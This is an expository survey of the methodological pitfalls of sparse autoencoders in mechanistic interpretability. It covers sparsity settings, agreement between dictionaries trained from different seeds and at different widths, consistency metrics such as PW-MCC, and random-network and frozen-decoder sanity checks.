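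*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies features so sparse that they almost always occur alone. An SAE then has zero error if it rebuilds each feature direction, and with more latents than features it can do so in many ways. In an example with four features, the error is close to zero although none of the learned directions matches a feature. The paper's basic loss contains only reconstruction error. Adding an L1 penalty would help here, because when a feature occurs alone, the penalty is smallest if a single latent pointing in the feature's direction rebuilds it.

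Training can also get stuck before it reaches zero error. In another example from Tang and colleagues, the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One latent fires for both and outputs (½, ½), and the other never fires. As long as the same latents stay active, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error, although a perfect solution exists. Tang and colleagues prove that such spurious minima exist for a wide range of mixed latents. They propose "anchoring", which ties some latents to known feature directions. This improves recovery, but the researcher must already know some of the features.

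Zhou and Klindt study when a trained network represents its features linearly, using a classifier whose correct answers depend on n′ independent combinations of the underlying variables. If the layer has at least n′ dimensions, the best possible network represents those combinations linearly. If the variables are also sparse and satisfy the spark condition, sparse dictionary learning can then recover each variable, even when there are more variables than dimensions. With fewer than n′ dimensions, the best network is generally nonlinear. In simulations with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones at every width tested below 8, but not at widths of 8 or more. An SAE trained on too narrow a layer would therefore rely on a false assumption of linearity, and its reconstruction score would not reveal this.

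### Choosing how many features are active

The L0 of an SAE is an assumption about how many features the network uses at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested what happens when this assumption is wrong, using artificial activations with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 are active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, also limited to 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88. A researcher comparing the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would have rejected the true dictionary.

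The trained SAE reconstructs better because it uses correlations between features. When it can't activate a latent for every active feature, it can reduce the average error by adding to each latent a little of the features that usually accompany it and subtracting a little of those that are usually absent when it is active. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry acquires a negative component of Harry Potter. The paper proves that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training would move away from it even if it started there. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, though many latents remained correct.

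To detect a wrong L0 without knowing the features, they compute the average absolute cosine between all pairs of latent directions. This average should rise when L0 is wrong, because mixed latents share components. On the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing also worked best at about 200, and this agreement is useful because probing relies on labels that are not used to compute the cosines. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

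Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the check mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, since for Gemma the curve was nearly flat over a wide range. Another limitation is that the artificial features were perpendicular, so low overlap was correct by construction. If a network gives related concepts similar directions, a dictionary that reproduces those directions accurately will have a higher average overlap than one that makes them less similar.

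### Independence and one-dimensional features

The L1 penalty also assumes that features occur independently. If the noise is Gaussian, minimising the SAE loss is the same as finding the most probable latent strengths under a prior proportional to exp(−λ Σ z_j), up to the scale of λ. This prior is a product of one term per latent, so it treats the latents as independent. But real concepts often imply or exclude one another, as being a poodle implies being a dog.

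The penalty is a sum over tokens, or over patches in an image, so it treats those as independent too. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) shows that shuffling an image's patches does not change the loss. The objective therefore does not favour a latent that covers a whole object over latents that cover scattered pieces of it. In DINOv2, neighbouring patches predicted a patch's activation better than random patches from the same image, so the independence assumption is false there.

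Their alternative splits each patch's code into a part that varies smoothly across the image and a part for local detail. On DINOv2, its latents matched labelled concepts better but reconstruction was worse, as one would expect if the best reconstruction and the best concepts are different things. The method also did better on artificial data, but this is weaker evidence because the team generated those data with the same kind of smooth and local parts.

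An SAE latent also has only one direction, so it cannot represent a two-dimensional feature as a unit. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Four latents, pointing both ways along the two axes, can reconstruct every day exactly with an average L1 penalty of about 1.27 times the circle's radius. Seven latents, one per day, reduce the penalty to exactly the radius. An SAE with enough latents will therefore learn seven separate features, and its perfect reconstruction will not reveal the circle. Peng and colleagues accept that such shapes occur but consider them compatible with one-dimensional features. They found that small sets of latents trace out the arrangement of dates and of colours, and argue that correlations between features can produce it. Both descriptions can fit the same activations, so reconstruction error cannot show which is correct.

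### Choosing the shortest description

One way to choose between lists of features is to compare how concisely they describe the activations, as Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose for SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*. This measure counts against lookup tables because, although a wide dictionary may need only one active latent, naming one latent out of 131,072 takes 17 bits, while naming one out of 512 takes 9.

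In the French-and-dog layer, choosing by description length can reverse the choice made by the L1 penalty. Suppose each property is present in half the texts, independently of the other, and a sender transmits which latents are on, encoding each latent separately. With the two-feature list, each latent takes 1 bit, so a text takes 2 bits. With the three-feature list, each latent is on in a quarter of the texts and takes 0.81 bits, so a text takes 2.43 bits. The two-feature list therefore gives the shorter description, although its average L1 penalty is higher (1 compared with 0.85). The three-feature list gives the shorter description if the properties are usually both present or both absent. With both present in 45% of texts, neither in 45%, and each alone in 5%, the two-feature list still needs 2 bits per text, but the three-feature list needs only 1.57.

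This is an improvement because the answer now depends on how the properties occur, but it also depends on encoding each latent separately. A sender who encodes the whole pattern at once needs the same number of bits for both lists, because each of the four possible texts has exactly one pattern on either list. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object on practical grounds that the method requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, so it cannot select an L0 for a dictionary of a given size.

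### The atomic-features test

Peng and colleagues instead derive predictions that could disprove the linear representation hypothesis. They postulate that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, with no negative strengths, and that no 2K of the directions come close to cancelling. They call these directions atomic features. Their uniqueness theorem also requires the features to occur in every combination of K, with strengths that vary freely enough. Then no other list that meets the same condition on cancelling can describe all the activations with fewer than K features at a time. Any list of fewer than M directions must use at least 2K of them for some activations.

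For the French-and-dog layer, the theorem's answer depends on the strengths. If both properties are either on or off, the three-feature list describes every text with at most one feature, and the theorem makes it the atomic list. If a text can be French to any degree and about dogs to any degree, one feature at a time is no longer enough, and the two-feature list becomes the atomic one. The theorem thus identifies the most economical exact description, and the postulate includes the further assumption that the network uses it.

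Real SAEs are far too small to hold every feature, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result, the recovery principle. An SAE with m latents, trained with the right K, finds every feature that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the nth most common feature falls as 1/n², the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of m, though many more were recoverable in the team's simulations.

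If the principle holds, features in a small SAE should persist in all larger ones. The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. These figures should have been much lower if larger SAEs only split features into finer ones. The team also tried k-means, a standard clustering method, and its clusters did keep getting smaller as their number grew.

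Two directions counted as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. That is loose for this question, because a latent for one feature could match a latent for that feature mixed with another. For example, (1, 0) and the composite (1, 1)/√2 have a cosine of 0.71. Matching latents by when they fire, a useful second check, gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

The theory also makes a bolder prediction, that a general feature can seem to vanish in a medium-sized SAE and return in a large enough one, which should have room for it again. The medium-sized SAE may replace the general feature with several composites, each made of that feature and a more specific one. Peng and colleagues looked for this in three labelled hierarchies, of word beginnings, places and species. On average, latents matched the labels best at the two largest SAE sizes, at every level of the hierarchy. Some improvement was likely anyway,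 because larger dictionaries have more latents to choose from. The return of a lost feature is stronger evidence, and they found cases of it. The best latent for words beginning with "a" became worse as the SAE grew, and then recovered.

However, this dip disappeared when the team allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. This fits their theory, which assumes the right K, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If a general feature fails to return in a large SAE, a defender can always reply that the limit was still too tight, unless K can be measured independently.

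## Repeating the measurement with another dictionary

Researchers can check a score computed from a learned dictionary by training another dictionary on the same activations and computing the score again. The network hasn't changed, so any change in the score comes from the dictionary. Researchers have varied the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights, the number of latents, the architecture and the amount of training data. If a conclusion fails to hold under any of these changes, it depended on a particular dictionary, though it may be wrong even if it holds under all of them.

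### Changing the seed

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries starts with matching their latents. Suppose a layer has three neurons, which respond to French, dogs and legal text. One SAE learns a latent for each. A second SAE, trained from another seed, learns the same latents for French and legal text, but its third latent is a mixture with direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). The cosines between the directions are:

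| First SAE | Second SAE: (1, 0, 0) | Second SAE: (0.8, 0.6, 0) | Second SAE: (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Dog | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Legal text | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine assigns the mixed latent to "dog", and the average cosine is (1 + 0.6 + 1)/3, or 0.87. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, two of the three pairs qualify. But the mixed latent is closer to "French" than to "dog", so if several latents may share a counterpart, all three latents of the second SAE meet the threshold. The agreement between these two dictionaries is therefore 0.87, 67% or 100%, depending on the rule.

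In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) computed the best one-to-one matching between two SAEs' latents twice, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Allowing several latents to have the same counterpart made almost no difference on these real dictionaries.

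Using more seeds did not solve the problem, since about 35% of the latents in any one of nine SAEs for Pythia-160M had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good automatic labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted when it fired with a score of 0.865, but its closest match in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A clear label therefore does not guarantee that a second run would find the same latent.

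Overlap was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents, and it rose with longer training. It was also lower for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest strengths, than for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see which latents recur. For each latent, they recorded the share of the other SAEs that had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About half of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth recurred in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much text still left about 8% of the latents unstable.

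Automatic labels for unstable latents mentioned word fragments more often than those for stable latents (39% of labels, compared with 11%). The unstable latents also mattered much less for reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. A score that depends on overall reconstruction should therefore change fairly little with the seed. This is less reassuring for someone looking for a rare feature, because an average over ordinary text gives little weight to a latent that seldom fires.

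### Subspaces that recur when directions do not

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs span a similar subspace of activation space, even though the individual latents differ from run to run. They approximated one SAE's unstable latents using the main directions of variation among another SAE's unstable latents. This worked almost as well as using the first SAE's own main directions.

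A simulation shows how this can happen. It used artificial activations in 32 dimensions, generated from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds nearly always recovered the other 80. They also found the plane, but latents for the 20 features in it recurred only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails and sparsity cannot pick out the original 20.

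The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker because the unstable latents have an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace that large. The team also acknowledges that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent. Researchers whose latents change with the seed can still check whether their conclusion holds for the subspace those latents span and, if it does, make the claim about the subspace instead.

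### Changing the width

When two SAEs differ in width, the smaller one could simply contain part of the larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error, a method they call stitching. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covered that information and adding the latent duplicates it. They call this a reconstruction latent and use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding it alongside them.

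A GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest latents in an SAE half that size had cosines of around 0.3 with it. When the phrase latent was active, squared error rose by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and 0.29 in the larger one. This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The number of novel latents is less certain, because the team classified them using cosine cutoffs chosen after exploring the data, 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.

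Besides adding latents, larger SAEs had some that each resembled several latents of the smaller SAE. This suggests that these latents are the kind of composites that training for sparsity favours, such as one latent for blue squares instead of separate latents for blue and for squares.

Leask and colleagues looked for composite latents by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE described 49,152 directions with 2,304 "meta-latents", using an average of four per direction. The direction for "Albert Einstein" split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time.

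The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the directions. This is well above chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random direction in 768 dimensions. The latents of the large SAE therefore share components, but this doesn't prove that the components are the network's real units. The meta-SAE is trained to be sparse, like the SAE it analyses, and a later layer could respond to the Einstein direction as a whole even though that direction is a sum of others.

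Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width gives a list of features that is unique, complete and impossible to split further, and they recommend choosing the width to suit the task. Measures such as capacity or a feature count are often not tied to a particular task, so anyone who reports one should give it for several widths.

### Similar scores from different latents

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on loss recovered, and other benchmark scores often failed to improve with more data. The latents themselves kept changing. For an SAE on Gemma-2-2B that limits the number of active latents per batch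 of tokens (BatchTopK), the results were:

| Training tokens | Same counterpart by encoder and decoder | Also a cosine above 0.7 in both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well while having few closely matching latents, so similar reconstruction scores are no reason to expect similar features.

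The middle column overstates agreement. In one pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the smaller training run responded to medical words, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. The starting weights may also have contributed to the matches. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. This would almost never happen by chance among more than 16,000 latents, so the SAEs probably started from the same random values.

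### When the ranking changes

Researchers often want to know which SAE design is better, and the ranking of designs could in principle stay the same from one dictionary to another even if the individual latents do not. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven designs on eight measures, using more than 200 SAEs. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for all designs, but feature absorption, the failure in the dog-and-poodle example, got worse for most.

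Most designs also did worse on spurious correlation removal as the dictionary grew. This test starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on, say, gender when predicting profession. The researcher removes a few latents linked to gender and measures how much better the classifier predicts profession. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, were the exception. They generally improved on this test as they grew, and their absorption got only slightly worse.

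A researcher would therefore prefer a wider dictionary based on reconstruction alone, but usually a narrower one based on absorption. The best design also depends on the measure. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven, but Matryoshka SAEs did best on several tests of whether latents separate concepts. Their advantage on spurious correlation removal did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting hurts the wider SAEs. They also trained all widths for the same number of steps, so the wider dictionaries may have needed more training.

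Small differences between designs are even less reliable. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three seeds each and scored them on SAEBench. On nine of the scores, each seed produced a different winner. This would happen three times in eight if the winners were random, so it is weak evidence about any one score. A better test compares the variation between designs with the variation between seeds and between checkpoints of the same run. Only 7 of 34 scores passed, and four of those measure reconstruction. The rank correlation between scores was also only 0.08 for the four variants, compared with 0.44 for a set of very different SAEs. If each variant is trained only once, the highest score may reflect the seed rather than the design.

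### Agreement as a form of validation

If disagreement between runs counts against a dictionary, agreement might count in its favour. Agreement is an attractive measure because it doesn't require knowing the true features. Duan and colleagues (2019) had already used it to choose between disentanglement models in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), scores each model by its median similarity to others trained with the same settings from different starting weights.

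*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) states the two assumptions behind UDR. Models that have separated the factors should resemble one another, apart from the order and sign of the factors, and models that have mixed them should differ. Duan and colleagues checked UDR against scores computed from known factors. Where the two disagreed most, they inspected the models by eye and judged UDR more accurate, which gives the method some support, though it is subjective.

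For SAEs, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries with n directions a_i and b_j, it is

PW-MCC = max over one-to-one matchings π of (1/n) Σ_i |cos(a_i, b_π(i))|

In the example with French, dogs and legal text, this measure is the average, 0.87. It is close to UDR, which *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) computes as the median of such averages over pairs of runs.

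Song and colleagues reached a PW-MCC of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Two random lists of the same size would score at most about 0.15, so chance does not explain the agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.51 for the rarest group of latents to 0.96 for the most common. Pairs of latents with similar directions also had similar automatic descriptions. But the team had tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to what a typical SAE would achieve.

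Song and colleagues found TopK designs the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose, and also Gerasimov and colleagues, found more agreement with an L1 penalty. Differences in tuning may explain part of this. Song and colleagues' L1 SAE also had more latents that rarely fired, which lowers an average taken over all latents. In the GPT-2 experiments, the L1 SAEs were more stable but had worse reconstruction. One had an explained variance of 0.833 and 0.3% unstable latents, while a TopK SAE with about as many active latents had an explained variance of 0.892 and 9.8% unstable latents.

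To test whether agreement between runs indicates that SAEs have found the true features, Song and colleagues generated data from known features and matched the SAEs' directions against the true ones in the same way. When the SAE had as many latents as there were features, agreement between runs and the match with the truth rose together during training and ended at similar values. With 160 latents for 80 features, the match with the truth was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77. With 80 latents for 800 features, the match was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. Song and colleagues therefore regard PW-MCC, the agreement score, as a practical lower bound on the match with the truth.

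Part of that gap may come from how the latents are counted. With 160 latents and 80 features, the comparison with the truth uses only the 80 best-matching latents, while the comparison between runs includes the spare ones. Disagreement between runs does show that the data and the training method don't determine the whole list, so neither list can be the unique one. It doesn't mean that every latent is wrong, since two runs can both find the true features and differ only in their spare latents.

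High agreement is harder to interpret, because PW-MCC can exceed the match with the true features. In the earlier example with "dog" at (1, 0) and "poodle" at (0, 1), the sparsity penalty favours the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. If two runs both learn these directions, their PW-MCC is 1, but their match with the true features is (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 0.85. In the tests with 80 and 800 features, Song and colleagues drew the features uniformly at random, so no feature implied another and this error was unlikely to appear.

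UDR is weakest in its second assumption, that wrong solutions differ from one another. SAEs with the same training objective can converge on the same wrong solution. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the true dictionary whatever the seed. Principal component analysis is a more extreme case, because it returns the same directions every time on the same data. Its runs agree perfectly, but this agreement is not evidence that the directions are the network's features. Nelson and colleagues use a stricter test of agreement that also compares which latents fire on each input, since two SAEs can have the same dictionary and use it differently.

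Agreement between SAEs rules out some errors. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, so the SAE's objective alone did not produce the agreement on the trained model. How much more agreement shows depends on what the runs had in common. Both Gerasimov and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose gave all their SAEs the same data in the same order, so a latent that recurs could still reflect a peculiarity of that text. Training on separate datasets, as Peng and colleagues did, is a harder test.

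Shared starting weights are easier to overlook. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection for the Gemma models, had started from the same seed. An earlier study had used this collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depend on the shared seed. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs that score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations even though their directions hardly move from their random starting values. Two such SAEs would agree almost perfectly if they started from the same seed, but hardly at all otherwise.

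## Random controls

SAE directions that stay near their random starting values show what score an SAE can get without learning its directions. A score that is evidence of learned features should fall when a researcher replaces the learned part with random values. If it doesn't, citing it as evidence of that learning is circular.

The best-known example again comes from neuroscience, where in 2009 a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotional situations, because the team had not corrected for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any full analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. As an example, the paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews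 through a language model with random weights. Several components of the model's activations correlate with the sentences' sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicts the sentiment with some success.

The usual correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations. But many interpretability scores may be far above chance and still no higher than a random network's. The correction would not help with these, so the relevant baseline for them is a random network.

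### Randomising the network or the dictionary

To test whether an SAE's score depends on what the network learned, a researcher can give the network random weights and train a new SAE on its activations. To test whether the score depends on what the SAE learned, the researcher can keep the trained network and fix part of the SAE at random values.

Clear automatic labels for an SAE's latents could be used to support two claims, which need different controls. One claim is that the network has learned the labelled concepts. If latents from a random network get equally clear labels, the labels may describe only the text. The other claim is that the SAE's directions are the network's features, and testing it requires a comparison with random directions in the trained network. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise treat the two controls as challenges to different sources of apparent interpretability.

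*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists controls that need less compute, including shuffling the labels, re-randomising a single block of the network and rotating the activations at random. Rotation suits claims about individual neurons, as in the older work on image classifiers. It would be useless for a new SAE trained on the rotated activations, because the SAE could learn the rotated directions.

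### Frozen dictionaries on trained language models

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They used three controls:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when the latent should fire.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random. The SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
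- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or more, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from observing an ordinary SAE during training. 5% of the way through, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved.

The team trained ordinary and frozen SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, each on 500 million tokens of web text. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. In their summary, the frozen controls score 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs; 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72; and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72.

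These three figures do not belong to the same control. The 0.69 comes from the fully frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. The 0.87 also appears to be the soft-frozen decoder's, although the paper's text gives 0.88. The following results are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
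|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single control matches the trained SAE on all four scores. The frozen decoder does well on probing and badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. The frozen encoder is clearly behind on all four. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5.

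Causal editing here means changing latents so that the model gives, say, a different country for Paris while its other answers about Paris stay the same. The score averages success at changing the one answer and at preserving the others, so an edit with no effect would get about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, and the SAE with a frozen decoder only about 0.05 above it.

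The frozen-decoder control still trains the encoder, which computes the latent strengths that a probe uses. Automatic labels also depend on the encoder, because they describe when a latent fires. The control's probing score of 0.69 is therefore good evidence that a latent can predict a concept even when its decoder direction is random, but not that random firing patterns predict concepts equally well. The frozen-encoder control tests random firing patterns, and its score was lower.

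Even the frozen directions contain some information about the data. Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, because this worked better than choosing directions uniformly. With uniform directions, explained variance fell from 0.570 to 0.430 and one-latent probing from 0.692 to 0.669.

The soft-frozen decoder is still further from random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the chance of any starting direction lying within cosine 0.8 of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The SAE therefore almost certainly can't learn that feature's exact direction. But it can get part of the way. If r is a latent's starting direction and f a feature perpendicular to it, both of length one, the direction

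d = 0.8 r + 0.6 f

also has length one and satisfies the constraint, and its cosine with f is 0.6. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a great deal about a feature, and the high editing score is weaker evidence against learned directions than the control's name suggests.

This objection is less serious under a tighter constraint. When the team raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, a latent could reach a cosine of at most about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Explained variance dropped to 0.691, but the editing score was still 0.681 and the one-latent probing score 0.637. These two scores are poor evidence about the latents' directions because they changed so little when the directions had much less room to change.

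The paper's statement that its controls "match" trained SAEs is too strong, judging by its own significance tests. These compared trained SAEs with five frozen variants across two SAE designs and three layers, giving 30 comparisons per score. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for causal editing. However, some of the frozen variants were weak, and one on Llama evidently failed to train, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance. With only three seeds, a non-significant difference also isn't good evidence of equality. In the table, the trained SAE scores 0.029 higher than the frozen decoder on one-latent probing, and its standard deviation across seeds is 0.026.

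### Where the gap is wider

Probing with five latents instead of one separates the trained SAEs from the controls somewhat better. The best control scored 3.0 to 7.9% lower than the trained SAE, and in five of the six combinations of layer and SAE design, the gap was larger than with one latent. Shi and colleagues report the interpretation that learned latents work better together without being better individually. These percentages understate the gap, because guessing scores 0.5. As a share of the trained SAE's gain over guessing, the gap is 7 to 18%. The trained SAEs therefore have a real advantage, but most of the score doesn't depend on full training.

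The causal-editing result depends heavily on the layer. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the controls between 0.48 and 0.52. The SAE that failed to train scored 0.485. No dictionary at those sites did much better than an edit with no effect, so the similar scores are not evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones. Shi and colleagues therefore treat layer 12 as the informative case.

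Makelov and colleagues found a much clearer difference when they tested how well SAEs could control a circuit that researchers had already mapped in GPT-2, which completes sentences about Mary and John. SAEs trained on the task with frozen random decoders were much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same task at changing the model's answers by editing a few latents. This shows that a frozen-decoder control can detect learned directions when the test depends on them. Yet the frozen SAEs did about as well as ordinary SAEs trained on general web text. Only the frozen SAEs in that comparison had trained on the task's sentences, so it is uneven, but the result is still a concern for anyone planning to use a general-purpose dictionary for such edits.

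In all these controls, some part is still trained. Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with completely random ones on CLIP, the image model, but only by looking at the images that activated their latents. Some trained latents had clearer themes at two of the four layers, while many at the other two were ambiguous. A numerical comparison would be more useful.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

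Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. In one version, they redrew the entries of every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. They also used the models' weights from before training.

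A second control tested whether the labelling procedure could fail at all. It used the trained network but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so that "dog", for example, had no consistent representation.

The team then scored automatic labels for 100 latents from each SAE. For Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while scores for the network with inconsistent tokens were near chance. Explained variance was broadly similar for the trained and randomised networks. The team could not compare loss recovered, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the SAE. In the smallest models, labels for the randomised networks scored noticeably lower than labels for the trained ones.

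One reason for the overlap may be that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. If an input vector is a sparse sum, x = Σ z_j d_j, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = Σ z_j (W d_j)

The directions change but the strengths don't, so the result is still a sparse sum. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, these seemed to make activations easier to describe sparsely, even when the input had no sparse structure. They leave open which effect matters more. Either way, an SAE on a random network may be describing something real, such as the current token.

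Most of those descriptions seem to be simple. To measure this, the team computed the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens in the texts that activated it most strongly. This entropy is zero for a latent that fires on only one token. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In the randomised networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

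Entropy therefore distinguished networks that the label scores did not. But it was also high for the network with inconsistent tokens, whose latents had no clear meaning, so it isn't a measure of quality. A high value shows only that a latent fires on many different tokens. Researchers still need a label score or another test to tell whether those tokens have anything in common.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had seen much the same pattern in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer language model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not find convincing interpretations for them.

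When the first version of Heap and colleagues' paper appeared, a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* used this earlier work to explain the new result. "Fires on this token" is the easiest label to write and to check, so a dictionary full of single-token latents gets good scores. The entropy results support this explanation. But a high label score still isn't evidence of learned computation, because a dictionary of trivial latents can get one too.

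The paper's first title said that SAEs can interpret randomly initialised transformers. The later version, listed by ICLR, blames the metrics, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones. The later version is the better reading, because other measures, such as the share of latents that recur across seeds, do fall when the network is random.

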